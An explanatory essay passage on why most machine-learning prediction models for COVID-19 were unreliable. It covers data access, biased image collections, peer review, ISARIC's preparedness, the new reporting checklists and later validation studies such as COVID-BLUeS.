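In the first seven months of 2020, researchers published about 30,000 papers on the coronavirus. More than 1,000 of them had "machine learning" or a similar term in the title or abstract, according to Vega and colleagues. Wynants and colleagues accept that the earliest studies were done under severe time pressure. Roberts and colleagues say that urgency led many teams to use image collections with obvious biases, such as those that used small children as the comparison patients.

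Haste can explain why a team in March 2020 used whatever data it could get, but it is a weaker excuse for errors that would have taken little time to avoid. For example, most developers who fitted a regression did not publish its equation, though they already had it and could have pasted it into the paper.

The same errors were common before the pandemic, and reviewers have rated older clinical prediction models at high risk of bias about as often as the COVID-19 ones. Vega and colleagues also cite a review by the statistician Gary Collins, who later worked on the living review. It covered 33 papers whose developers had tested their model on a separate dataset, and in 12 of them that dataset came from the same centre at a different time. Wynants told MIT Technology Review that the pandemic had drawn attention to problems "we've been dragging along for some time".

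So the rush probably multiplied the number of poor models more than it lowered their average quality.

### Data that teams could not get

Early in the pandemic, the economist Wim Naudé wrote that "a lack of data, and … too much data" were hampering AI, and that neither problem was likely to be solved in time to help much. *Data science and AI in the age of COVID-19*, published by Britain's Alan Turing Institute in 2021, summarises workshops that 96 people attended in November and December 2020. The point participants made most consistently was that robust and timely data mattered and were sometimes lacking.

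In March 2020 the British government opened its records further than usual, issuing a notice that required the National Health Service (NHS) to share confidential patient data for work on COVID-19. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the Turing report, participants credited these looser rules with much of what went well. One result was OpenSAFELY, a secure platform on which researchers can analyse more than 58 million NHS patient records. They must publish their code, and a public register logs every time they run it on real data.

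Some hospital data were unavailable early on, and some academic groups got access more easily than others. Datasets used different standards and often had no documentation, so researchers could not tell what was missing or how biased the rest was.

The workshops are useful testimony but limited evidence about prediction models. The participants were people who work with data and had applied to take part, and they discussed all of data science, including official statistics and the effects of lockdown. This may be why the Institute's executive summary, which credits researchers with many contributions to the national response, is more positive than the conclusion MIT Technology Review drew from the same report.

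Lack of access to data explains why so many datasets were small. The median new model was developed using only 74 patients with the outcome, too few even to test an existing model properly. Five hospitals with datasets of this size, each working alone, would produce five models and could not test any of them properly. If they pooled their records, they would have 370 patients with the outcome and could test one model by leaving out each hospital in turn.

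Small datasets do not explain why teams built new models instead of adjusting existing ones to new places. Wynants and colleagues point out that adjusting a model takes less data than building one, and it usually gives more reliable predictions.

Teams with no hospital partner relied on public image collections. Roberts and colleagues conclude that these were neither large enough nor good enough to train reliable models. They prefer a database whose managers check each submission to one that releases doubtful images immediately. After criticism, Joseph Cohen, who had started the most popular collection, added a note asking users to "please not claim diagnostic performance of a model without a clinical study".

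### Teams without doctors or statisticians

According to MIT Technology Review, many tools came either from AI researchers who could not spot medical flaws in the data or from medical researchers who lacked the mathematical skills to correct for them. An analysis by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, gives some indirect support to the claim about AI researchers. It measured how far they moved from their usual topics when they published on COVID-19, and found that specialists in core AI and computer science moved further than people who already worked across disciplines. The analysis does not show that those who moved furthest wrote worse papers.

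Roberts and colleagues recommend that journals choose reviewers from both medicine and machine learning. In their own quality screening of papers, four of the five pairs of reviewers combined a clinician with a non-clinician.

Teams with mixed expertise make mistakes too. Derek Driggs, one of the leaders of that review, told MIT Technology Review that his group had trained a model on a mixture of scans taken lying down and standing up. People scanned lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, so the model learned to predict severe disease from the patient's position. The group noticed the error, and catching such errors is perhaps the main benefit of broader expertise. Driggs's informed guess was that working with clinicians and sharing models openly would solve "maybe 50%" of the problems the review identified, but nobody has measured this.

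### Peer review and rewards

Preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, do not fully explain the mistakes. Only 69 of the 412 studies in the living review were available solely as preprints, and the review's figures show that peer review did not remove the problem.

From the third update onwards, Wynants and colleagues added only peer-reviewed papers to their review. The final update added 499 prognostic entries to the existing 107, and 545 of the 606 were at high risk of bias. Even if all 107 older entries were among the 545, at least 438 of the 499 new ones (88%) were also at high risk, close to the 90% for the whole set. Journals accepted much the same kind of weak models that preprints had spread a few months earlier.

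Many researchers blame academic incentives for these mistakes. Bilal Mateen, a doctor at the Wellcome Trust who helped edit the Turing report, told MIT Technology Review that academics gain little in their careers from checking existing results or taking a tool from the laboratory to the bedside. Wynants said that the models were nearly all alike and that something useful might have existed by mid-2021 if their developers had tested existing models instead of building new ones.

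The living review's counts fit this account, with 381 new models and 225 external validations. Fewer than 225 teams did the validations, because one study can test many models. A single London study supplied 22 of them, the only ones at low risk of bias.

Career incentives are one possible cause of the imbalance. Another is that researchers who wanted to test an existing model often could not get its equation, as Damen and colleagues found.

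More validation would not have been enough unless it was also done better. None of the other 203 validations was at low risk of bias, mostly because they had the same problems as the new models. Any reward for testing models would have to depend on the quality of the test, or it would produce more unreliable papers.

### What ISARIC had in place before 2020

Some groups did assemble large datasets quickly. The best example is the British arm of the International Severe Acute Respiratory and emerging Infection Consortium (ISARIC), which produced the data behind both 4C scores. ISARIC is a network of clinical research groups formed after the 2009 influenza pandemic so that doctors could start collecting data as soon as the next outbreak began.

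Members of the International Severe Acute Respiratory and emerging Infection Consortium (ISARIC) and the World Health Organization had already written a general protocol for studying patients with any severe new infection, with a standard form for recording them. The British researchers had obtained ethics approval in England in 2013 and kept their study on standby. They began enrolling patients in early February 2020 and had more than 20,000 by 19 April. Docherty and colleagues conclude that countries should keep such studies ready between outbreaks. The PRIEST team had a similar head start from its influenza study.

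Money and size therefore explain only part of ISARIC's success. ISARIC had finished the slow steps, such as agreeing on what to record and getting permission to record it, before anyone knew the virus existed. A team that started from nothing in March 2020 had to do all of that during the surge, or skip it by using one hospital's records or images from the internet.

Even with preparation, Knight and colleagues did not publish the 4C Mortality Score until September 2020, months after the peak of Britain's first wave and too late to help in the weeks when hospitals most feared running out of beds. A sound new model will probably always miss the start of a new epidemic, because enough patients have to fall ill, and then recover or die, before anyone can fit it. Researchers can sooner test the scores and single measurements that doctors already have, as Gupta and colleagues did with just 411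 patients.

Policy proposals after the first waves mostly concerned data. In November 2020 the Royal Society urged the British government to invest immediately in better systems for timely, secure access to data, in its *Submission to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee inquiry*. The science academies of the G7 countries called for "data readiness" before their governments' summit in June 2021. The World Health Organization was then considering a contract that would let researchers move data across borders in an emergency. Mateen called his hopes for such plans "naïvely optimistic", though he thought the pandemic had revived them.

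### Two new checklists

Methodologists who had criticised the models also revised the reporting guideline for prediction model studies. TRIPOD, which Wynants and colleagues recommend, dates from 2015 and lists 22 items that a paper on a prediction model should cover. In 2024 a group that included Collins and Karel Moons, who both worked on the living review, replaced it with TRIPOD+AI, which has 27 items and applies to both regression and machine learning.

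| Problem in the COVID-19 papers | What TRIPOD+AI adds or makes explicit |
|---|---|
| Researchers could not rerun the work | Authors state whether their data and code are available |
| Readers could not tell what was planned in advance | Authors say where to find the protocol and registration, or that there is none |
| Papers did not explain how images were prepared | Authors describe how they prepared the data |
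| Accuracy varied between hospitals and countries | Authors report any such differences they examined |
| Errors might fall on particular groups of patients | Authors describe what they did about fairness and give results for key subgroups |
| Measurements were missing at the bedside | Authors explain how users should handle missing or poor data |

These are real gaps, but most of the failures counted in the living review broke existing rules. The 2015 version already asked papers to report the full model, how missing data were handled, and measures of both ranking and calibration. Developers ignored it, and journals published the papers anyway. A longer list will change little unless editors enforce it. Even then, a paper can report every item and still describe a flawed model, such as one built on 74 events.

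PROBAST+AI updated PROBAST in 2025. The original had 20 questions for every study. The new version has 16 questions on the quality of a model's development and a separate 18 on the risk of bias in its evaluation.

A model's development and testing should be judged separately because a badly built model can still do well in a sound test. Xie's model, from China, is not among the seven new models that Wynants and colleagues rated at low risk of bias. But in a sound test in London it predicted death as well as age did, and they include it among the models worth testing further. A reader who saw only "high risk of bias" beside the original paper would discard it. Separate judgements also make it clear that even a carefully developed model needs testing elsewhere.

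So far there is little evidence that checklists improve practice. The 2023 review of reviews that used PROBAST found that levels of bias had stayed stable over time, although TRIPOD had been available since 2015. Agreement between raters was low, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. The review also came out before both new checklists, so it does not cover their effects.

### Mpox, and COVID-19 again

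The 2022 outbreak of mpox, then called monkeypox, gave researchers a chance to do better with a new disease, but one group collected skin pictures from Google and photo libraries. The group credited Cohen's COVID-19 collection as its inspiration and did not mention the criticism of that collection.

The group's model had to separate mpox from chickenpox and, in a second task, from everything else. It scored 88% on the second task. When Vega and colleagues repeated that task with the skin lesions covered, their version scored 91%.

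The events that followed resembled those of 2020. The dataset appeared in a preprint in June 2022, and at least six peer-reviewed publications had cited it by the end of November. In one, researchers used the images and wrote that experts had verified them, but Vega and colleagues found no evidence of this. When they contacted the researchers, they learned that the work had been part of the group's graduate training. They blamed the students less than the supervisors, reviewers and editors, and a publishing culture that presses researchers to produce more papers faster.

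Researchers have kept publishing COVID-19 classifiers long after quick tests removed most of the need for them. Swaraj, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?*, criticise earlier X-ray models for learning from features outside the lungs and for padding small datasets with altered copies of the same images. They cite an estimate that about 30% of the COVID-19 images contain objects such as heart-monitor wires, which the negative images lack. To address this, they remove everything outside the lungs from the images before training. This helps by removing letters and borders, but wires that cross the lungs remain, as do differences in sharpness or contrast between sources.

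The team reports a precision of 95.21%. But its published procedure divides one pool of images by image number, with 65% for training, 15% for tuning and 20% for testing, so any shortcut in the training images is also in the test images. The team chose this kind of test, which misses shortcuts, even though it had read the literature on them.

A weaker example is *COVID-19 Prediction Based on CT-Scans of Lungs Using DenseNet Architecture* (Sanyal and Gao, 2022). Its network predicted both infection and severity correctly from CT scans in about 76% of cases. The paper did not appear online until August 2025, but it is a student project from May 2022, so it is better evidence of how long such work circulates than of current practice.

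The most informative later study, *COVID-BLUeS* (Wiedemann, de Korte-de Boer and colleagues, 2025), tested older models on new patients. The researchers recorded lung ultrasound videos of people who came to a Dutch emergency department with symptoms between February and May 2021, and analysed 63 patients, 33 of whom had COVID-19. One of the models, a neural network that some of the same researchers had helped develop, had reached 87.8% accuracy on the public collection used to build it, which includes teaching videos chosen because they show obvious disease. Its accuracy on the Dutch patients was 65%, compared with 52% for calling everyone positive. With 63 patients, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so even the top of the range is below 87.8%.

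Retraining on the Dutch data helped, and the best of the image methods reached 79%. That figure is probably a little high, since the team compared about a dozen methods on the same few patients. The image methods also beat the human readers, who scored at most 65%, but those readers were two fourth-year medical students.

The study also shows how other groups could have reported accuracies of 98% or more. Each video lasts a few seconds and has about 86 nearly identical frames. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of all frames to training and the rest to testing, about 69 frames of each video go into training and 17 into the test. The network can then classify a test frame just by matching it to a video from its training data. When Wiedemann and colleagues deliberately made this mistake with their own data, accuracy rose to 98%. Several peer-reviewed papers on lung ultrasound had divided their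 data this way.

In other respects the team did what the critics of 2020 had asked for. They decided in advance whom to include, kept each patient's videos together, published the dataset and compared the images with ordinary clinical information. A random forest that used only symptoms, vital signs and blood tests reached 84%, while the best combination of images and clinical data reached 83%.
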